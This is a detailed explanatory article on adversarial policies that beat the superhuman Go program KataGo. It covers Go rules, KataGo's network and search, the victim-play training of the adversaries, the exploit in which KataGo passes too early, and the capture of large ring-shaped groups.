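# Adversarial policies against KataGo: how weak players beat a superhuman Go program, and why search did not stop them

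## How KataGo plays, and the Go needed to follow the attacks

KataGo is the strongest program for the board game Go that anyone can download, and it plays far above the best humans. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this program, using only legal moves, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting well beyond human strength. The same program loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals, so the players can't be ranked by who beats whom. Researchers call a way of playing an adversarial policy when it wins mainly by making one particular opponent blunder, rather than by playing good Go. The program under attack is the victim, and the program trained against it is the adversary.

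Following what goes wrong in those games takes a little Go and a fairly exact picture of how KataGo picks a move.

### Go on a small board

Black and White take turns putting a stone on an empty point of a grid, 19 by 19 in serious play. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along a line form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In the diagram below, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point. The column labels skip the letter I, as is standard in Go diagrams.

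```
    A B C D E F G H J
9   . X . X O . . . .
8   X X X X O . . . .
7   O O O O O . . . .
6   . . . . . . . . .
5   . . X O . . . . .
4   . X O . O . . . .
3   . . X O . . . X .
2   . . . . . . X O X
1   . . . . . . . . .
```

The white stone at H2 has one liberty left, at H1. It is in atari, which means Black can capture it on the next move. White can't rescue it. If White extends to H1, the pair has liberties at G1 and J1, but Black then takes G1, and the pair is in atari again and can't escape. Go players call such a stone dead even though it is still on the board, and they often don't capture it.

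The black group in the top left corner is alive. White surrounds it completely, and its only liberties are A9 and C9, but White can fill neither. A white stone at A9 would have no liberty and would capture nothing, because Black's group would still have C9. Enclosed empty points like these are called eyes, and White can't capture a group with two of them unless Black fills one. One eye isn't enough. If Black played at C9, the group's last liberty would be A9, and White could play there and capture seven stones, because captured stones come off the board before the capturing stone needs a liberty.

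The shape around C4 is a ko. Black can play D4 and capture the white stone at C4. The new black stone then has a single liberty at C4, so White could capture it back, and the two players could repeat this forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so White has to play somewhere else first. Most rule sets also have a superko rule, which bans any return to an earlier board state.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only they surround. White adds a fixed number of points, komi, to compensate for moving second. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, so on a full board of 361 points Black needs at least 184 to win.

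Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues instead used a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands, except that the referee removes enemy stones inside any group that could not be captured even if its owner always passed. The first successful attack depended on this difference between dead stones and captured ones. KataGo has options that make it behave more like a human at the end of a game, and the researchers switched them off. KataGo was trained under randomly chosen rules, and its developer, David Wu, estimated that this variant made up between a few percent and 20% of the data, depending on how strictly one counts, which was more than any other single configuration.

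The second attack, which produced the 97% figure, depends on a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a ring around other stones. Here is an invented example on a seven-by-seven board.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   . X X X X X .
6   X O O O O O X
5   X O X X X O X
4   X O X . X O X
3   X O X X . O X
2   X O O O O O X
1   . X X X X X .
```

White's sixteen stones form the ring. Black holds every point that touches it from outside and has seven stones inside. The ring's only remaining liberty is E3, where Black can play to capture all sixteen stones. Moving first doesn't help White, because a white stone at E3 would fill the ring's last liberty while Black's inner group would still have D4. Like any other group under the rules, a ring needs two eyes or enough liberties, but its liberties lie both inside and outside, and a correct count has to include both. In the attack games the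 ring belongs to KataGo, the board has much more room, and the capture is many more moves away.

### What the network computes

KataGo combines a neural network, which judges a position in one pass, with a search that looks ahead. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the network receives 22 yes-or-no features for each point of the board, including whether a stone is there, its colour, and whether the point may be part of a ladder (a running chase in which one side keeps putting the other in atari). Another 19 numbers describe the whole game, including the rules and which of the last five moves were passes.

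KataGo uses two outputs to guide play. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Auxiliary heads predict things like the opponent's next move and which player will end up owning each point of the board. They play no part in choosing moves, but training on these extra predictions speeds up learning because each game provides only one result but the final ownership of 361 points.

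Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network at the time of their main experiments, which they named Latest. The literature still uses that name, although newer networks now exist. Latest is a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board outward from small neighbourhoods. It has 40 blocks of layers and about 47 million parameters.

### How the search picks a move

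KataGo can play without search by choosing the move its policy head rates highest. Normally it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures one position at a time, starting from the current position at the root. Each step is called a visit. The number of visits per move measures how much a player searches, and one visit means no search.

In a single visit, the search starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one move at each position, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. It adds that position and runs the network on it. The search then includes the value head's estimate in the average for every position on the path back to the root. If the new position is a finished game, the search uses the actual result instead.

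The interesting part is how the walk chooses among moves. Suppose the walk stands at position $x$ and considers a move leading to position $c$. Wang and colleagues give this score:

$$\bar V(c) \;+\; \alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the mean of the value estimates over $c$ and all the positions the search has added below it. $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the probability, or prior, that the policy head gives to the move. $S(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$ and everything below it, $S(x)$ is the same count for $x$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When it is the root player's turn at $x$, the walk takes the move with the highest score. At the opponent's turns the values still measure the root player's prospects, so the search subtracts the bonus and takes the lowest score, on the assumption that the opponent will pick what is worst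 for the root player.

The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the search has made 100 visits below a position, spread over three moves. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and a mean value of 0.70, so it scores about 0.77. Move B has a prior of 0.30, 19 visits and a mean of 0.60, so it scores 0.75. Move C has a prior of only 0.05, one visit and a mean of 0.55, but it scores 0.80 because its low visit count gives it a large bonus. The next visit therefore goes to C. If the value head rates the new position there at 0.45, C's mean falls to 0.50 and its score to about 0.67, and the search returns to A. In this way the search occasionally visits an unlikely move, but visits it more often only if the value head's estimates are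 favourable.

A move the search has never tried has no mean, so KataGo gives it the parent position's mean minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. The search is therefore slow to try implausible moves once it has tried the plausible ones.

The averaging matters as much as the selection rule. If a thousand positions below a move are each estimated at 0.99 and one more turns out to be a lost game, the mean drops from 0.990 to 0.989. It falls much further only as the search sends more visits down the losing line, which the opponent's minimising rule encourages.

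When the visits run out, KataGo draws a move at random, with probability proportional to $S(c)^{1/\tau}$, rather than playing the move with the best mean. Here $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. At $\tau = 1$, the three moves in the example, with 80, 19 and 1 visits, would have chances of 80%, 19% and 1%. At $\tau = 0.5$, move A would have a chance of about 95%, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the chance of playing the most visited move approaches 100%.

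KataGo's search differs from this textbook version. Since version 1.11.0, in March 2022, it has searched a graph instead of a tree, so that two orders of play that reach the same position can share their results. This saves computation, but all the estimates still originate from the value head, except those for finished games.

### Learning from its own games

KataGo learned Go by playing itself, with the current network and search picking the moves for both sides. The policy head learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value head learns to predict which side will win. Search usually plays better than the raw policy, so imitating it improves the policy, which in turn improves later searches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learns the same way. KataGo mainly made this training more efficient, with changes that included the auxiliary heads and a mix of large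 and small searches. Late in training, the large searches used 1,500 visits and the small ones 250.

Early versions of KataGo took little computing power to train by the standards of the field. KataGo became stronger than two earlier open programs, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the volunteer-built Leela Zero, after 513 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 chips (a GPU-day is one chip running for one day). *Updates and a New Run*, from Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted the early project, describes a 19-day run on at most 28 of these chips.

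Latest took far more compute to train, and Wang and colleagues had to estimate how much. KataGo's third major run took 6,730 V100 GPU-days, according to the project's records. After that, volunteers around the world donated computing time, and nobody kept a tally of the hardware. The researchers therefore scaled up the third run's figure by the amount of training data. Latest learned from about 2.9 billion rows, against 1.2 billion at the end of the third run, which gives 15,881 V100 GPU-days. They call this a lower bound because the volunteers ran larger networks with more search per move, so each row should have taken more compute. They acknowledge that the bound could fail if the volunteers' machines reused far more cached evaluations than the earlier ones did. They also estimate that the training took about 57 million games.

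Researchers later tested why KataGo still had this serious weakness after so much practice against an equal opponent.

### What "superhuman" rests on

No human had played Latest in a formal match, so the claim that it is superhuman depends on a chain of comparisons using Elo ratings. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player.

Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest without search has a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. They start from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, searching 80,000 visits per move. They assume from this that it would win more than 90% of its games against the strongest living player, who was rated 3,845 at the time, which puts it at 4,245 or more. ELF OpenGo's final version was about 150 points stronger. KataGo's first published network was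 slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits, and the researchers assume the same holds at 80,000, which puts the network at 4,395 or more. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against this network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points, and going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds an estimated 834. Subtracting both from 4,395 gives 2,738.

Search adds strength quickly. The paper estimates that Latest reaches a rating of about 3,063 with 8 visits, within the world's top 500, and about 4,500 with 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human. The researchers estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, while Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64. This difference doesn't affect the main results, since the most important games used 4,096 visits or more.

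The first step is probably the weakest. Wang and colleagues point out that a record of 20 wins and no losses is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. That rate corresponds to a gap of about 280 points, not 400. Using 280 would lower every later figure by roughly 120 points, but Latest at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above any human.

The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is slightly awkward because the paper's main finding is that transitivity fails. I don't think it is a serious problem, because every program in the chain was trained to play Go well against strong opponents, while the adversary was trained to beat one opponent.

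Two checks don't depend on the chain. On the online Go server KGS, bots running a slightly earlier KataGo network without search ranked among the top 100 players in Europe. This roughly fits the estimate, although online ratings are noisy and people can replay a bot until they find its habits. A more direct test came in July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily, in *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, values that handicap at roughly 18 points and reports that KataGo searched 26,000 variations within a 20-second limit. If that figure counts visits, it is a few hundred times the superhuman threshold.

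Shin had put his chances at about 10% before the match, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as calling a win in an even game "currently impossible". He had studied KataGo for months, and afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Three games are a small sample, but they are consistent with the Elo chain, which also favours KataGo in an even game.

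### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since Latest. Volunteers are still generating games, more than 106 million since the public run began in November 2020, according to the project's training site. Version 1.16.0, from April 2025, began recording extra training data for experiments with new kinds of output head. Version 1.16.4, from October 2025, added an experimental cache for evaluations, according to its release notes.

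The larger change came on 29 July 2026, when version 1.17.0 added official support for transformers, the network type behind most language models. The developers describe their transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. They uploaded the first ones to the public run in late August, began switching self-play to them, and on 15 September ended support for versions before 1.18.0. The strongest confidently rated network on the site is now a transformer.

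This reverses an earlier finding. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go networks and concluded that transformers seemed to suit the game less well than convolutional networks. A small convolutional network was slightly stronger than a transformer with five times as many parameters. Their training run was far smaller than KataGo's, so the KataGo developers' newer results are better evidence about playing strength.

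The site rates networks only on games against other KataGo networks, and the developers warn that this may mildly inflate the ratings. The same caution applies to the Elo chain. Such ratings measure progress against similar opponents, not against adversaries. Both attack papers predate the 2026 networks, so their win rates are for older versions of KataGo and for the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained themselves.

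## How the attacking programs were trained, and the first weakness they found

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how badly it can lose to an opponent that trains only to beat it. The attack on KataGo gives an estimated lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

### What counts as an attack

In Go one side's win is the other side's loss, which makes it a zero-sum game. Each side in such a game has a minimax value, the best average result it can guarantee against perfect play. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let $u(\pi,\nu)$ be the average result of a player with strategy $\pi$ against a player with strategy $\nu$. The exploitability of $\nu$ is the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the minimax value $v^*$:

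$$\max_{\pi}\, u(\pi,\nu) \;-\; v^*$$

If both players take Black equally often, $v^*$ is 0. Exploitability then runs from 0 for a perfect player to 1 for a player that some opponent always beats. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the maximum. Researchers can instead train one opponent and measure how often it wins. That opponent can't do better than the best possible one, so its average result is a lower bound on the maximum. If an adversary wins 97.3% of its games, its average result is 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.946. An adversary's failure is very weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit, because a better adversary may exist.

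Before the attack, there were decent reasons to expect that KataGo would be hard to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own, and in a zero-sum game nobody can exploit such a strategy. Real self-play has no such guarantee, but a program at professional level might still have come close. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. On that view, self-play might cycle between strategies early in training, but a program as strong as KataGo should have stopped doing so.

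In Wang and colleagues' setup, the adversary plays one side of the game and can only place stones or pass. It can't alter the victim's input or force its moves. The victim is frozen, so it doesn't learn from its losses. The attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but can't see the weights (the numbers that training sets). Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. KataGo's weights can also be downloaded, so a real attacker would have more access than the researchers allowed themselves.

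Training KataGo for longer or more efficiently could also produce a program that beats the old version by playing better Go, so a high win rate alone does not make this an attack. The researchers therefore track how much training the adversary needs and look for a cycle in who beats whom, such as amateurs beating the adversary that beats Latest. If the adversary had won by playing better Go, the amateurs should have had no chance. One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the adversaries by hand and won with both colours.

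This test has a small gap because the adversary predicts its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, and a novice doesn't play like KataGo. The researchers conjecture that a better model of the human would not have helped the adversary much, because their adversaries already do worse against other versions of KataGo. They didn't test this, but the novice beat the first adversary so heavily that a better model seems very unlikely to have changed the result.

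### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, a program plays both sides and learns from the moves of both. Wang and colleagues replaced one side with the frozen victim and called the procedure victim-play. The adversary trains only on data from its own turns, because training on the victim's turns too would teach it to imitate the victim.

The rest of the adversary's training mostly follows KataGo's own. The adversary searches with 600 visits per move. The researchers switched off several features that make KataGo a better teacher for humans, such as handicap games and randomised komi.

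The adversary's network is far smaller than the victim's. Its architecture, b6c96, has 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels (a channel is one of the values the network stores for each point on the board). Latest has 40 blocks and 256 channels. One evaluation takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations in the adversary's network and 33 billion in Latest, nearly 50 times as many.

The researchers started the adversary from random weights because copying the victim's weights would have broken the gray-box rule. They also wanted the adversary to explore, and a copy of KataGo might just have turned into a stronger Go player. But a random network loses almost every game against a professional-level one, and the value head learns little from a long run of losses. KataGo's auxiliary heads help because they can learn from which player ended up owning each point, even in a lost game.

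### Searching with the victim's replies

The search needed the largest change. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will play the reply that the searching program judges strongest. This suits self-play, but an adversary using it would miss the mistakes it is looking for.

Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if the victim replies wrongly and loses otherwise, and the victim's policy head gives the wrong reply a probability of 70%. An ordinary search soon sends nearly all its visits to the correct reply, so it estimates that the trap has almost no chance of winning. If the search instead samples replies from the victim's policy head, about 70% of its visits go to the wrong reply, and it estimates the chance of winning at about 70%.

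Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS, does the latter. In the basic variant, A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), the walk down the tree picks a random move from the victim's policy head $\pi^v(x)$ whenever it is the victim's turn at position $x$. At the adversary's own turns it takes the move with the highest score, much as before:

$$\bar V^{A}(c) \;+\; \alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S^{A}(x)-1}}{1+S^{A}(c)}$$

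Here $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's own policy head, and the superscript $A$ marks a different way of counting. Give each position $y$ in the tree a weight:

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the victim is to move at } y \text{ and the game is not over}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$S^A(c)$ is the total weight of $c$ and everything below it, and $\bar V^A(c)$ is the weighted mean of the value estimates over the same positions. Once the search has used all its visits, the adversary draws its move with probability proportional to $S^A(c)^{1/\tau}$. The search probably ignores the victim's turns because the adversary's network never trains on them, so its value estimates there would be poor.

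A-MCTS-S is a nearly perfect model of a victim that doesn't search. The remaining difference is that KataGo, at the root of a search or when it plays without one, runs its network on several rotated and reflected copies of the board and averages the results:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{root}}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1}\circ\hat\pi\circ g$$

The set $G$ is a random selection from the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Each $g$ in $G$ transforms the board, the policy head evaluates the transformed board, and $g^{-1}$ maps the move probabilities back before they are averaged. The variant A-MCTS-S++ copies this averaging, so simulating the victim takes up to eight times as much computation. It won no more often than A-MCTS-S in the researchers' comparison.

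Neither variant accounts for the victim's search. Search corrects some of the policy head's errors, so A-MCTS-S underestimates a victim that searches and may set traps that fail. A-MCTS-R (for "recursive") runs the victim's own search at every position in the tree where it is the victim's turn. This model of the victim is most accurate when the inner search uses the victim's real settings and number of visits, but the real move may still differ because KataGo's search is partly random.

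A-MCTS-R multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million visits of simulated search to choose one move against a victim with 4,096. The researchers therefore trained with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to measure how much a perfect model of the victim would help. However, simulating even a small part of the victim's search helped against victims that search heavily.

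They also proposed A-MCTS-VM (for "victim model"), which would account for search with less computation. The attacker would fine-tune a copy of the victim's network on the moves the victim actually plays against the adversary, and sample from that copy instead. This takes no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S, but copying the network requires its weights. Training a predictor from scratch would remove that requirement and allow a black-box attack, with no access to the victim's network. The researchers expected this to need an enormous number of games, because an earlier attack of this kind used tens of millions of time steps to imitate much simpler control programs.

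### From weak victims to strong ones

A random network would still learn very slowly if it faced Latest from the start, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a series of victims that get gradually stronger. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, or saved versions of the network, from throughout its training.

The first adversary began training against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It played against six networks in turn, ending with Latest, and moved on to the next whenever its win rate passed 50%. All six played without search.

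The curriculum for the second adversary had 28 stages. The first victim was a very early checkpoint, no larger than the adversary's own network, and the curriculum took eleven stages to reach Latest without search. After that the victim stayed the same, but its visits doubled at each stage, from 2 up to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games at each of these later stages before moving on. Each game takes more computation as the victim's visits increase, so the late stages account for most of the computation but few of the games.

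Both adversaries got worse against their first victims as they moved through the curriculum. Early in training, the second adversary's attack on the first checkpoint worked badly against later networks. By the time it could beat Latest, it could also beat the checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training, but not the one it had started with. The first adversary's win rate against its original victim fell to about 22% as it specialised in Latest, even though Latest is the stronger player. The researchers conclude that different checkpoints have different weaknesses, so an adversary may have to discard what it has learned more than once during training.

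### Earlier attacks and rival methods

Attacks that use only ordinary moves began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to compete in two-player games. The adversaries won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. They also caused very different activity in the victim's network than normal opponents did. Further training against one adversary protected the victim from that adversary, but the researchers could find another by repeating the attack.

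Adam Gleave later led the attack on KataGo with Tony Wang. The robot results had left open whether the weakness belonged to self-play in general or only to players that weren't yet very good. The victims in those simulations were the best of their kind but still far below human ability, and an adversary there can often win by causing only small changes in the victim's movements. Attacking a Go program was a way to find out, since self-play had produced superhuman programs in Go.

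At about the same time, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for training an approximate best response, an opponent that exploits a given program as fully as it can. Its search also used that program's policy. The trained opponent beat a private replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica didn't search and in 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

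The 65% has to be judged against the replica's strength, but the replica had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated its strength through chains of other programs. A chain through GnuGo, an old and weak program, put it among the world's top 300 players. A chain through Pachi, a stronger program, put it between a top-100 player and the best human, and a chain through AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol put it slightly above Lee. These estimates are too far apart to say confidently whether the replica was superhuman. The attack on KataGo was tested against much stronger victims, which used up to 10 million visits per move.

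Similar attacks beat two unrelated programs, so a bug in KataGo is an unlikely explanation for the weakness. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to AlphaZero-style training as a whole. Two programs aren't enough to show that, because both also used the same general type of network, which could be the cause instead.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for positions that a program misplays, without training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that make no difference to the outcome. To check this, they used a 40-block KataGo network with 800 simulations (roughly, visits) per move. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. The attack succeeded if the program chose a good move in the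 original position but, in the altered one, chose a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 0.5.

With two extra stones, this worked against KataGo's network without search in 92% of games. It still worked in 68% of 19 games when KataGo used 50 simulations. Three amateur players looked briefly at 100 examples and agreed in 90% of cases that the extra stones were meaningless. The amateurs could always see that the program's new move was wrong when it had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

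Much of the effect seems to come from the record of recent moves in the network's input. The extra stones became the latest moves in that record, and the network relied heavily on the last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two orderings of the same moves, the attack's success rate with one extra stone fell from 84% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered record makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move, which is very unlike anything in its training. They add that an attacker who could place the opponent's stones would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. This is a good argument against treating the method as a way to win games, and Lan and colleagues themselves write that they had not found a way to steer a program into the bad positions. It is a weaker argument against the finding that two irrelevant stones can completely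 change the network's judgement. An amateur looking at the same board would usually still see the right move.

Later researchers have searched for losing situations in other games. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, attacked TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. His method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps an archive of difficult situations for each cell. It repeatedly alters a stored situation and measures regret, which is roughly how much better a reference program would have done from there. If the regret is higher than before, the new situation replaces the old one. The archive ends up with many kinds of failure, whereas victim-play tends to settle on one. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on trained agents that use large language models and a method for identifying critical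 states.

### A win by passing

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary, the pass-adversary, on about 92,000 games using 20.4 V100 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computation they estimate was used to train Latest. With 600 visits per move, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest playing without search. David Wu, KataGo's developer, independently confirmed the weakness.

The pass-adversary typically takes one corner of the board and leaves stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo then passes. The adversary ends the game by passing too, and wins on the count. An invented seven-by-seven board shows how this can happen. KataGo is Black and moves next.

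```
    A B C D E F G
7   . . . X . . .
6   . O . X . O .
5   . . . X . . .
4   X X X X X X X
3   O O O O O O O
2   . . . O . . .
1   . . . . . . .
```

The white stones at B6 and F6 are dead. Human players would remove them and give Black the whole upper part of the board, 28 points. White has 21 points and a komi of 6.5, so Black wins by half a point.

Under the Tromp-Taylor rules the two stray stones stay on the board. The 16 empty points in the upper part touch stones of both colours, so they count for neither player, and Black scores only its 10 stones. White scores its 21 points, the two stray stones and the komi, 29.5 in total. The modified version doesn't remove the stray stones either, because Black's group isn't yet safe from capture. If Black kept passing, White could in theory capture the group by filling the space on one side and then the other. Black could keep playing and capture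 both stray stones without losing points under area scoring. If Black passes instead, White passes and wins by 19.5 points.

The researchers examined 250 games of the real attack. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them. In the other three it didn't pass, and it won. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

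The adversary's small network estimated its chance of winning these games at 98.6%, close to the true figure of 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions. The researchers conjecture that Latest hadn't learned to because the games look very different from the ones it played against itself.

Crude strategies could sometimes exploit this weakness too. The researchers wrote four simple attacks by hand, including one that plays random moves as near the edge of the board as possible. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. The weaker network at the start of the pass-adversary's curriculum lost every game to the edge attack. The hand-written attacks usually needed the komi to win and almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so its training had found a better strategy than placing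 stones at random.

A small amount of search by KataGo stopped the pass-adversary. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, the adversary won all 160 games when Latest played without search, but only 15.3% when Latest used 8 visits. A-MCTS-R, which models the victim's search correctly, raised the win rate at 8 visits to 87.8%. When Latest used 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and the attack no longer worked at 32 or more. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help. The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so the pass-adversary never beat a superhuman player.

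The search probably recovers so fast because it scores finished games by their real result. Looking just two moves past the current position can therefore reveal that passing loses.

### The dispute over scoring

Many Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. Lan and colleagues write that people normally apply Tromp-Taylor scoring only after capturing all the dead stones, and that the pass-adversary "still loses to KataGo based on realistic judgments". Others suspected that KataGo passed because its settings made it imitate human manners, since a human might well pass in the same position.

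KataGo's settings did not cause its losses. Wang and colleagues had switched off the human-like options, and they ran most of their games with a command that doesn't support those options. KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, in a position where it could have won by playing on.

This makes the pass a real blunder, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. KataGo's estimate of 134.5 points may well be close to what human players would count, so it misjudged how the game would end but made little error about which stones were dead. The pass-adversary shows that a very long self-play run can leave a gap in how a program applies its own rules. It is weak evidence that KataGo misreads positions in a way that would matter to a human player, and the researchers needed a different attack to show that.

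### Forbidding the pass

The researchers first patched the passing weakness by hand with the pass-alive defence, a change to KataGo's code that sets the probability of passing to zero after the search. KataGo can then pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, which is space enclosed by groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. The defence also forbids moves inside that territory, because KataGo might otherwise fill in its own eyes when it can't pass.

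The pass-adversary then lost all 1,600 games, which confirms that it had won only because of the passes. Against ordinary Latest, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The researchers call the two versions roughly equal, although both results are a little too far below half to be chance. The defence also makes KataGo keep playing games that are clearly over, which would annoy human opponents, and it relies on knowledge of Go that people had to write into the program.

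It also created a new weakness. Sometimes a black group and a white group without eyes enclose each other, and their only liberties are two empty points that they share. Whoever plays on one of the points leaves their own group with a single liberty, and the opponent captures it by playing on the other. Go players call this a seki, and both groups survive as long as neither side plays there. Near the end of a game, the right move is often to pass.

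In one position that Wang and colleagues show, ordinary Latest with 128 visits passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version can't pass there, so it has to play in the seki and loses its stones, which gives White a win by 25.5 points. The researchers found the problem when they trained an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. This adversary beat the defended KataGo by repeatedly setting up similar positions, but it lost to ordinary Latest.

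The researchers tested every attack that beat the defended version of KataGo against the ordinary version too, because an attack that depends on the defence doesn't show a weakness in KataGo itself. The adversary that started from random weights and went through the 28-stage curriculum also beat the ordinary version. It won by capturing large ring-shaped groups, so its wins didn't depend on the defence or on how dead stones are counted.

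## The cyclic attack: how the games are won, and who can repeat it

The cyclic-adversary, trained through the 28-stage curriculum, won all 1,048 games against the defended Latest without search and all 1,000 against ordinary Latest without search. It is far behind for most of a game, then captures a very large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones and wins, often by more than a hundred points.

### One game, move by move

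Wang and colleagues describe a typical win in detail, using an analysis by Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur Go player. KataGo plays Black and the adversary plays White. KataGo has the pass-alive defence switched on and uses 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

White opens so badly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Pelrine thinks a strong human would also have a large advantage in that position.

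At move 20 White begins a manoeuvre that it uses consistently in its games. It builds a small group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. The group can enclose only a two-by-two block of points, called a square four, which can't become two eyes even if its owner moves first. Elsewhere White plays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black takes the centre. The researchers suspect that Black's control of the centre helps White later, because a program that is strong in an area often ignores new moves there.

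Starting at move 74, White spends the next hundred or so moves slowly closing a wall around the black stones that enclose its "dead" group in the top left. Meanwhile, those black stones link up into a ring around the group. White's wall now cuts the ring off from the rest of Black's stones.

Until White's move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thought the saving moves would be trivial for any human at KataGo's normal level, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them, but KataGo missed them. After move 189, Black could no longer save the ring. The game ran for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance to make up the loss.

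An invented nine-by-nine position shows the same kind of last chance. Black is to move.

```
    A B C D E F G H J
9   . . . . . . . X .
8   O O O O O O O X X
7   O X X X X X O X .
6   O X O O O X O X X
5   O X O . . X . X .
4   O X O O O X O X X
3   O X X X X X O X .
2   O O O O O O O X X
1   . . . . . . . X .
```

Black's ring has sixteen stones and two liberties, at E5 and G5. The black stones on the right are alive, and so is White's wall, which can make one eye along the top edge and another along the bottom. Black can save the ring by playing G5, which connects it to the living stones on the right, or E5, which threatens to capture the seven white stones inside. If Black instead plays somewhere along the top edge, White takes G5, leaving the ring with one liberty, and captures it whatever Black does next. The capture comes three moves after Black's mistake, so this trap has a moves-to-capture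 of three.

### KataGo's estimate while it loses

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring, when KataGo can usually no longer save it.

Wang and colleagues measured the error with log loss, which penalises a confident wrong prediction much more than a hesitant one. If KataGo gives itself a probability $p$ of winning and goes on to lose, the loss is

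$$-\ln(1-p)$$

If a player estimates a 50% chance of winning and then loses, the log loss is 0.69. If the estimate was 99%, the log loss is 4.6. In the games that Latest lost with 4,096 visits, its average log loss was higher than in ordinary self-play for most of the game. It fell close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

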